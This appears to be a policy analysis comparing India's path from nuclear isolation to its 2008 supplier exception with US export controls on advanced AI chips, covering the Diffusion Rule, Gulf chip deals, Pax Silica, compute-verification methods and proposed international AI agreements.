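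India is not on the list of arms-embargoed countries or among the five new destinations that need licences. Chip designers must now be in Taiwan or one of two groups of friendly countries to get the easier of two kinds of exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This requirement excludes designers in Israel but not those in India, which the United States placed in one of the two groups in 2018.

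### India's place in the AI Diffusion Rule

India came closest to compute denial in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had focused on China and other countries that worried the US government, but the new rule would have set limits for most of the world, in three tiers. The country counts in the table come from SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).

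| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies | Presumption of approval |
| Middle | About 150 others, including India | Presumption of approval up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, then presumption of denial |
| Third | 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country was allocated about 50,000 H100s over three years. The trade publication India Business & Trade mistakenly called this an annual limit in *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as small countries in the tier.

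*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that the rule was meant to reduce the number of surplus chips in circulation that might end up in China, because American officials could not watch every data centre in the world. India was in the middle tier because it was not one of the 18 allies, and the rule contained no accusation that it was passing chips on.

The cap had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. A company that met strict security conditions could also apply for its own allocation. An Indian company's allocation could have reached 320,000 H100s by 2027, according to the Indian research centre Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*. At the time, the Indian government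 planned to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 chips. The rule would therefore have barely limited the government's plans at first, but any company building a very large data centre in India would have needed Washington's approval.

Like the 1992 NSG rule, the Diffusion Rule restricted India through a general category without naming it. But the Diffusion Rule would have allowed substantial chip imports, while the NSG rule barred new reactor sales altogether.

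The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted in Takshashila Institution, *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*). Some supporters of controls also thought India's treatment was a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted to keep a system of tiers but give India, Israel and Poland better terms.

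BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026, including its control on the weights of advanced AI models, which had also never been enforced. India has therefore never been denied frontier compute. The comparison with its nuclear programme applies instead to China and any other state that might face the same controls.

### How the two cases compare

| Point | India's nuclear programme after 1974 | A state denied frontier compute in 2026 |
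|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Seven governments in 1975, 45 by 2008, deciding by consensus | A few companies, over which one government has great influence |
| Know-how | Much of the science published, and Indian engineers already trained | Many AI methods published, but chip manufacturing mostly secret |
| Useful life of equipment | Reactors run for 40 years or more | Chips lose much of their value within about five or six years |
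| Other sellers | France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, China | Mainly China, which is short of chips itself |
| Pace of the target | A 220-megawatt reactor remained useful for decades | Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year |

The small number of suppliers makes compute denial easier to enforce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. In the 1970s the United States had to persuade France and West Germany to restrict their nuclear exports too, and it could not get them to require full-scope safeguards. Today it can apply its own export law to many foreign manufacturers because they depend on American technology, although it still needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to control some machines.

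The most useful comparison for know-how is with enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges. He concluded that even developing countries could now build simple centrifuges with little or no foreign help. He argued that export controls could make this slower and harder, but that governments could not rely on them to stop a determined state. He therefore wanted more attention paid to why states seek nuclear weapons.

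India's enrichment programme partly supports him, because supplier denial seems to have limited its scale and quality without preventing it.

A modest plant of simple centrifuges can produce uranium for a bomb, and a centrifuge design from the 1960s still works. Frontier compute, by contrast, requires very large numbers of good chips. A state with an outdated chip factory can make useful chips, but to train the most capable models it would need an enormous number of them and the electricity to run them. Kemp's conclusion is therefore a poor guide to chip manufacturing, but it applies better to the methods for training models, which researchers can publish, copy or rediscover.

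India also had the advantage of long-lived equipment. CIRUS ran for 50 years, and India could add each new PHWR to those it already had. Chips can keep working for many years, but newer ones do much more with the same electricity, and large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. A denied state would have to keep replacing its chips while trying to add more.

India could also buy from other suppliers, such as France, which took over the fuel supply for Tarapur. For a country such as Iran, the obvious alternative to American chips would be Huawei's Ascend chips from China. In May 2025 the United States warned that using them anywhere in the world could violate its export controls, and under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions. China itself has no comparable foreign supplier.

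Writers disagree about whether nuclear controls are a good model for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, because chips, like fissile material, are physical, difficult to make and essential to the finished product. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn disagree in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, with many civilian users and private developers.

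The comparison with fissile material works well for the supply of chips, which is even more concentrated than the supply of uranium. It works much less well for the finished product, because a company that publishes an open-weight model can spread copies of it around the world, which is impossible with plutonium. A stock of chips that is impressive today will also be ordinary in a few years, while plutonium remains useful in a bomb for decades.

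Brookings raises a more practical objection, that limits on American chips encourage other countries to build computing industries without American companies. India did something similar in its nuclear program, and by May 2007 it had built 13 power reactors and several fuel-cycle plants outside safeguards. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who expect pressure on Nvidia to speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in saying that controls will fail, but controls do give countries a reason to develop their own chips. Whether a country can do so depends on how quickly it can make the machines, memory and chips it can no longer buy.

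### How long would it take to catch up?

A state can reach today's level of capability later with less computing power than today's leaders used, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation each year. India had no comparable advantage with its PHWRs, which needed roughly the same amount of uranium per unit of electricity from year to year.

Suppose a state has one hundredth of the compute available to the leading developers, and its supply does not grow. It will be able to match today's best models when the compute needed for them has fallen a hundredfold:

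Years needed = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute required)

If the requirement falls threefold each year, it takes about 4.2 years (4.605 ÷ 1.099) to fall a hundredfold. If it falls sixfold each year, it takes about 2.6 years.

The threefold rate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The sixfold rate is slightly above that range, so it is an optimistic case for the denied state.

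Frontier compute also grows during those years. Epoch AI's Sevilla and Roldán found in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The table uses fivefold annual growth.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years to reach today's frontier | Growth in the frontier's compute by then |
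|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, the slow end of Epoch's range | 7.8 | About 260,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | About 850-fold |
| 5.3-fold, the fast end of Epoch's range | 2.8 | About 86-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | About 63-fold |

In the threefold case, the state would match today's best models after 4.2 years, but by then it would have about 1/85,000 of the leaders' compute. With fourfold growth at the frontier, the leaders' compute would increase about 330-fold over the same period instead of 850-fold. The longest projection simply extends the assumed growth rate, and money and electricity would probably slow the leaders long before they reached 260,000 times their present compute.

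The result changes a great deal if the state can expand its own supply. If it doubled its compute every year, the threefold case would take 2.6 years instead of 4.2. If its compute grew fivefold every year, it would stay at one hundredth of the frontier and about 1.7 years behind. Continued access to new chips therefore matters more than the size of the gap when controls begin.

These estimates are probably too favourable to the denied state. They assume that it learns every improvement as soon as the leaders do, although companies now keep many of their methods secret. Epoch's estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to how well they do long, complex tasks.

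Epoch's average may also overstate how quickly the compute needed for a model falls for a state with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement depends on scale, so the methods that help a very large model most may do little for a small one.

A state that wants millions of people or thousands of automated programs to use a model also needs enough chips to run it after training. An open-weight model can save the state the cost of training, but the state would still need the chips to run it.

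The American limit on rented chips leaves a gap about as large as the one in this example. A data centre can rent up to 750 chips to a Chinese company without a licence. In early 2025, the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s, according to Takshashila. That is more than a hundred times as many, and the largest clusters have grown since.

### What China's experience shows

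China has bought few H200s since the United States began to allow their export. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

BIS had approved far more sales. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a congressional report released in November (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it still had approvals.

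The applications suggest that Chinese demand for foreign chips remained strong. If domestic chips had been plentiful and equally good, Nvidia and AMD would have had little reason to seek permission for millions of sales. But the figure may overstate demand, because suppliers can request more than their customers will buy.

Chinese companies do make AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best known. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has produced Ascend chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number of American chips that his agency later approved for Chinese customers. He was defending the controls, however, so he had a reason to choose a low figure.

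Huawei has partly made up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 it introduced a system that linked 384 Ascend chips and could outperform Nvidia's 72-chip system, but used about four times as much electricity. This is a reasonable strategy for a country with plenty of power, but it requires China's factories to make more chips, and they already have trouble producing enough.

Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than one might expect from these hardware figures. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is a rough measure of China's. Epoch AI estimated that lag at about three months on average in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated it at four to eight months that December. Both lags are far shorter than the 4.2 years in the example.

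One reason is that China had much more than one hundredth of frontier compute. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American export controls and could sell to China until October 2023. Other Chinese companies rented chips in South-East Asia. The United States is also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

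China's short lag is therefore good evidence that it can develop strong models with limited access to foreign chips, but poor evidence that it could do so with none. The November 2026 rule should provide a stricter test, but its effect on Chinese models will take time to appear because existing data centres have 90 days to apply for licences and companies can keep using the chips they already own.

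China is also unusually capable for a country denied frontier compute. It has a large electronics industry, many AI researchers and enough money to subsidise chip factories for years. Most of the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Cuba or Eritrea, have none of these. They could download an open-weight model, but they could not realistically build the industry needed to train a frontier model on domestic chips.

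### Why India buys its chips

India has taken a different course in computing than it did in nuclear power. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, subsidises the use of AI chips by Indian researchers and companies. Private data-centre companies provide the chips, most of which come from Nvidia and other American companies.

By late 2025 the government said about 38,000 chips were available, more than twice the upper end of its earlier plan. If the Diffusion Rule had remained, these chips could have used up a large part of India's allocation of 50,000 H100s, although some are less powerful than an H100. The limit would have constrained India sooner than its plans in early 2025 suggested.

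India is also building its own chip industry, but not yet for frontier AI. Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese company Powerchip are building a factory at Dholera, in Gujarat, to make chips with features of 28 nanometres and larger. Leading manufacturers introduced 28-nanometre technology in about 2011. It suits cars and household electronics, but is far behind what an advanced AI processor needs.

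Buying foreign chips makes sense while they are available, because a factory for the most advanced chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and India would still need foreign machines to equip it. But buying also leaves India more exposed to a cut-off than it was in May 1974, when Canada cut it off. India already had a plutonium plant, a fuel factory and engineers who could finish a half-built reactor. Today it has many skilled chip designers, but no factory that could make the AI chips it imports.

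## Could a state shut out of frontier compute be let in later, as India was?

The United States has already let in several states it used to refuse. Since late 2025 it has approved large sales of AI chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. None of the three could make such chips, whereas India had built most of a fuel cycle and tested nuclear weapons before its suppliers relented. The Gulf states offered money and political support, and Washington could withdraw their access much more easily than undo India's 2008 exception.

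### What India had that Pakistan and Israel lacked

Five conditions held when the NSG made its exception for India. Pakistan and Israel wanted similar treatment but met fewer of them.

| Condition | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability that denial could no longer undo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A powerful sponsor | The United States, which pressed every hold-out | China, which did not force the issue | The United States, but not for this purpose |
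| A large market | Plans for tens of thousands of megawatts | Small, and already buying from China | No nuclear power stations |
| A clean export record | No sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology | The Khan network | No known equivalent of the Khan network |
| Something to offer in return | Eight Indian-built reactors for inspection, and a counterweight to China | Little that Washington wanted | Little, because it does not admit to having weapons |

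Israel would have found India's bargain particularly awkward, because it could not have published a separation plan without acknowledging a weapons programme.

The biggest change shortly before the deal was that the Bush administration had come to see a stronger India as useful against China. Capability cannot explain why only India succeeded, because all three states had it. It also cannot explain the timing, because India had the capability 34 years before the exception.

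Sponsorship therefore looks like the most important condition, though three cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the others. India's market helped win over France and Russia, and its export record made the exception easier to defend. But the group decided by consensus, so neither would probably have been enough without an American president willing to press the states that were holding out.

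### Which conditions a state could meet for compute

Of the states under the chip controls, only China comes close to having a capability that denial cannot undo. The American decision to consider selling H200s to China resembles a concession to a country that was building its own industry. But the limit on rented chips followed ten months later, so China's capability has not led to a lasting exception.

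A chip industry is also a weaker bargaining asset than a bomb. India's weapons would still have worked even if India had never bought another reactor. A chip factory soon falls behind unless its owner keeps improving it, so suppliers keep some of their leverage.

India needed a sponsor to persuade 44 other governments, but the United States can change most of its chip rules alone. A state shut out of frontier compute therefore needs little beyond Washington's support, but if Washington regards it as an adversary, no other government can make the exception on its behalf.

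The closest equivalent to a clean export record is a record of keeping chips away from China. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. A small country can improve its record by checking buyers and policing its ports, which costs far less than building a chip industry.

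Many states could offer something in return for access, such as cheap electricity, land for data centres, investment in the United States, or a promise to stop using Chinese equipment. An oil exporter on good terms with Washington could therefore meet most of the conditions without making any chips. Unless their relations with the United States change, Iran, Russia and North Korea could meet very few of them, whatever they built.

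### The Gulf chip agreements

Before 2025 the United States blocked large chip exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. President Trump visited the region in May 2025 and signed AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But the first chips for the UAE went to American operators. In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the government had licensed the sale of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers, including Oracle, for projects there.

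Local companies gained access next, on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department let G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approvals as a precedent for later American deals on AI.

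The UAE went furthest when BIS moved it, in July 2026, into the group of friendly countries that India had joined in 2018. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has this status. BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It said the UAE had helped the United States in its war against Iran, was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, had invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy, and had built good export controls. (Semafor describes the trillion dollars as a pledge, which seems more likely for a country of that size.) The UAE also reaffirmed to BIS that it would match its own AI projects with investment in American ones.

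These reasons closely resemble India's conditions in 2008 (a strategic partnership, a market, an export record and something to offer), but they do not include the capability.

| State | What the United States has approved | Main conditions | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips without a licence for the government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | Every recipient and user must be on an approved list | Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 |
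| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain | Security and reporting | Further purchases still depend on American approval |
| Qatar | 300,000 advanced chips | American companies will own the data centres that use up to 200,000 of them | Approved on 23 November 2026 |

The Qatari sale is by far the largest. The US Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) put its value at tens of billions of dollars. SI stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new name for AI. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), QAI, a state company, will get the chips that do not go to American-owned data centres. That leaves QAI with at least 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as G42 or Humain could buy in 2025.

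Saudi Arabia is also hosting foreign customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest expansion are for an unnamed American customer.

The conditions cover who owns the chips, who uses them and where they go. In the UAE, BIS controls transfers within the country as well as re-exports, so an approved company cannot freely pass its chips to another company there. The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again.

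India never had to accept ownership conditions like these. Its state company owns and runs the reactors at Kudankulam, although Russia supplied them. American ownership in the Gulf gives Washington something like the influence it once had over Tarapur by supplying its enriched fuel. Chips need no refuelling, but an American operator remains subject to American law and can stop serving a customer.

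BIS could also reverse these decisions quickly. It made the UAE rule without a public comment period and put it into force the same day. By contrast, no single government can withdraw India's NSG waiver.

### Pax Silica and India

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the other six original signatories as Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The original group therefore left out India but included Israel, which had failed to get nuclear trade on the terms India received.

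The omission surprised many Indians and came during a trade dispute with Washington, according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*. Relations then improved. On 20 February 2026, ten weeks after the launch, India signed the declaration and the American ambassador welcomed the country as a "co-founder".

S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics ministry, said the important thing about joining the US-led Pax Silica coalition was access to technology, and that India needed a large enough part in the supply chain that others could not ignore it (Ahmad 2026, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*). India's nuclear planners had wanted similar security but sought it by making everything at home.

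Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* did not guarantee India any chips. The declaration commits members only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner, set conditions for joining or provide for inspections. India could already buy advanced chips without a licence.

The membership grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). They include the European Union, for which the European Commission signed in June. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the group is non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits, since Canada and Mexico are not members. The Carnegie Endowment saw the group partly as a way to promote American AI technology abroad.

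On 15 November 2026 India and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed that protecting sensitive AI technology from "hostile actors" was a shared task, and they planned working groups on supply chains, security and the use of AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called this an "exclusive small circle". Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggested a more useful test, which is whether partners' access to chips and other hardware changes.

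Membership may show that Washington regards a country as a partner, but BIS decides who gets chips. Singapore was a founding member and also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the release of the new American rules, under which Singapore needs licences for advanced chips, to 16 November, the day after it signed. Qatar, which signed at the same meeting, had its 300,000 chips approved a week later.

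Pax Silica is a poor counterpart to the NSG. Its members have no vote on American chip licences, so a state could join the group and still be denied chips.

### Separating civil from military computing

India's bargain required inspections at civil plants but not at military ones. This division is possible with reactors because a reactor stays in one place, uses a known amount of fuel and produces plutonium that inspectors can measure. Chips are much harder to divide this way because the same data centre can be used to design medicines and train a military system on the same day, without moving any equipment.

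Under the Gulf agreements, BIS controls who receives advanced chips but makes no general distinction between civil and military work. It approved both the UAE's armed forces and its civil ministries to receive them without a licence. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is based on where the customer has its headquarters, apart from an exemption for recommendation systems.

A closer copy of India's bargain would separate chips by origin. A state could put its imported chips in listed data centres open to inspectors, and keep the chips it made itself outside the arrangement. Inspectors would then know clearly which sites they could inspect, as they do in India.

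This would bring back the problem of freed uranium. Suppose a state has 20,000 home-made chips and splits them evenly between civil and military work. If it imports 10,000 equivalent chips for the civil work, it can move all 20,000 of its own to military work, doubling its military computing without misusing any of the imports.

Models create a further problem because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. An inspector can notice if plutonium is missing from one of India's listed reactors. But a state could train a model in an inspected data centre, copy it onto a disk and run the copy at a military site. The original would still be there, so an inspector would find nothing missing. To reproduce India's bargain, inspectors would have to control what happened to the model as well as the chips.

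Researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of check, which are at very different stages.

| Check | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, customer checks and site visits | Who holds the chips and who rents them | In use for export controls |
| Measuring how quickly a chip answers a signal | Roughly where the chip is | Working software, but voluntary when Nvidia developed it in 2025 |
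| Measuring power use and network traffic | Whether a data centre is training a large model | Research |
| Re-running parts of a training record | Whether a developer trained a model as it declared | Mostly proposals and small experiments |

The first kind is the most practical. Under the November rule, suppliers must look beyond the direct customer to any restricted company that ultimately uses the computing power. Katten explains that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier must presume that the use is prohibited. American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries must report every month.

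Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. This could show that a chip sold to Qatar was not in Beijing, but with a single server it could not show whether the chip was in Qatar or across the Gulf in Iran. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it elsewhere.

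Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes how inspectors might check the training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and the developer would keep a record of the data and steps between snapshots. Inspectors could repeat a few randomly chosen steps and see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. This would reveal a false account of the training if the inspectors knew about all the chips.

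None of these checks can reliably distinguish a civil purpose from a military one. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank or an intelligence agency, and the computation may be identical. The civil–military split in India's agreement therefore has only a weak counterpart in AI, and governments would do better to agree on limits they can measure. Inspectors could more realistically enforce a limit on the amount of computing or a ban on particular users.

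### Does India's case reward building first?

India's treatment may encourage states to build first and negotiate later. The argument has four premises:

- Excluded states want access and notice how suppliers treat others.
- India built the prohibited capability and then obtained better terms than the NPT offered non-nuclear states.
- It obtained those terms because it had built the capability.
- A state excluded from frontier compute could do the same at a bearable cost.

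If all four are true, excluded states have a reason to build. Good evidence supports the first two. Iran and Pakistan both cited India's treatment, and India did get better terms, though only after a long and costly cut-off.

It is more doubtful that India's capability caused the exception. The timing and the comparison with Pakistan and Israel suggest that capability alone did not win it. But capability did strengthen India's bargaining position once talks began, and it probably improved India's terms more than its chance of getting a deal. India could offer reactors for inspection because it had built them, and could reject the demand for an automatic cut-off after a nuclear test because its programme would survive without a deal.

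Whether other states could follow depends on the state. China can build an AI chip industry, but most countries under the American controls cannot. A government deciding what to do should compare its chances with and without building:

Building pays if (chance of admission after building − chance without building) × value of admission + value of the home industry itself > cost of building

The value of building chip factories depends on how much they raise a state's chance of being let in. A state with a 50 per cent chance after building gains little if it would have had a 45 per cent chance anyway. India's case is evidence about the chance after building, but the Gulf agreements suggest that friendly states can get in without building. For a wealthy state on good terms with Washington, courting the United States is a better plan than building chip factories.

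The incentive is much stronger for a state that has no realistic chance of admission. If both chances are close to zero, it will build whenever the industry is worth its cost, and India's precedent hardly affects the decision. States in between, with some industry of their own and uncertain relations with Washington, are the most likely to learn from India.

An obvious remedy is for suppliers to publish criteria for admission. If any state could buy chips once it accepted certain inspections, controlled its exports and respected agreed limits, a government could qualify through restraint and would have less reason to build a capability as a bargaining asset. The UAE rule falls well short of this, because BIS published a procedure and a deadline but judges each company case by case on American security and foreign policy interests.

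The nuclear record gives this remedy some support, since most countries accepted the NPT's published terms. But published criteria may not be enough. The suppliers waived their written rule for India when the United States wanted an exception. Governments can also write criteria to fit a favoured applicant, as Pakistan suspected when Grossi drafted terms for NSG membership in 2016. And a supplier that fears a particular state is unlikely to promise it chips in advance, even if that state formally meets every condition.

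The strongest of these objections is that suppliers can change their minds. Criteria reduce the incentive to build only if states believe that suppliers will admit those that qualify and refuse those that do not. That would require the United States to give up some of its discretion, and nothing in the Gulf agreements or Pax Silica suggests that it intends to.

### Late joiners in proposed AI agreements

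Several writers have proposed international agreements with clearer terms. Their proposals differ in what they ask of a new member and what it receives.

| Proposal | What a state would have to accept | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues (2023), *International Governance of Civilian AI* | National rules that meet a common standard, with certification by an international body | Trade in AI products and specialised hardware with other certified states |
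| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | A ban on advanced AI development outside one joint laboratory | An equitable share of the laboratory's benefits |
| O'Keefe (2024), *Chips for Peace* | Regulation of its own frontier AI, and cooperation to stop non-members from undercutting the agreement | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI |
| Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Limits on the size of training runs and tracking of AI chips | Continued use of existing AI, and the same restraint from others |

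Trager and colleagues have published the proposal that comes closest to setting admission criteria. An international body would certify whole countries, and certified states could refuse to trade AI products or chips with uncertified ones. A latecomer could qualify by changing its laws, whether or not it had an AI industry. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it does not address military use of the same chips.

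O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" puts more weight on sharing benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise receive few. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered nuclear technology for civil use. India's use of the CIRUS reactor for its 1974 test shows the risk of sharing equipment. A country given access to a finished AI system would have less control than one given chips, but it would also depend on the provider.

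The consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would share benefits among the states that signed, so a state would gain by joining rather than by building. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would go furthest in removing the advantage of building first, because the leading states, the United States and China, would head the coalition and accept restrictions on their own training. The NPT, by contrast, let the states that had built nuclear weapons first keep them.

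These conclusions are about the designs and are not presented as lessons from India, but India's case points to a difficulty that any of the four could face. The NPT also offered standard terms to latecomers, and the rule held until a large country outside the treaty became valuable to its strongest member. An AI agreement would face the same pressure to make an exception if a capable state refused its terms and offered to put only some of its data centres under inspection. An agreement led by both the United States and China might resist that pressure better, because each would have reason to block exceptions for the other's friends, as China has blocked India's application to join the NSG.
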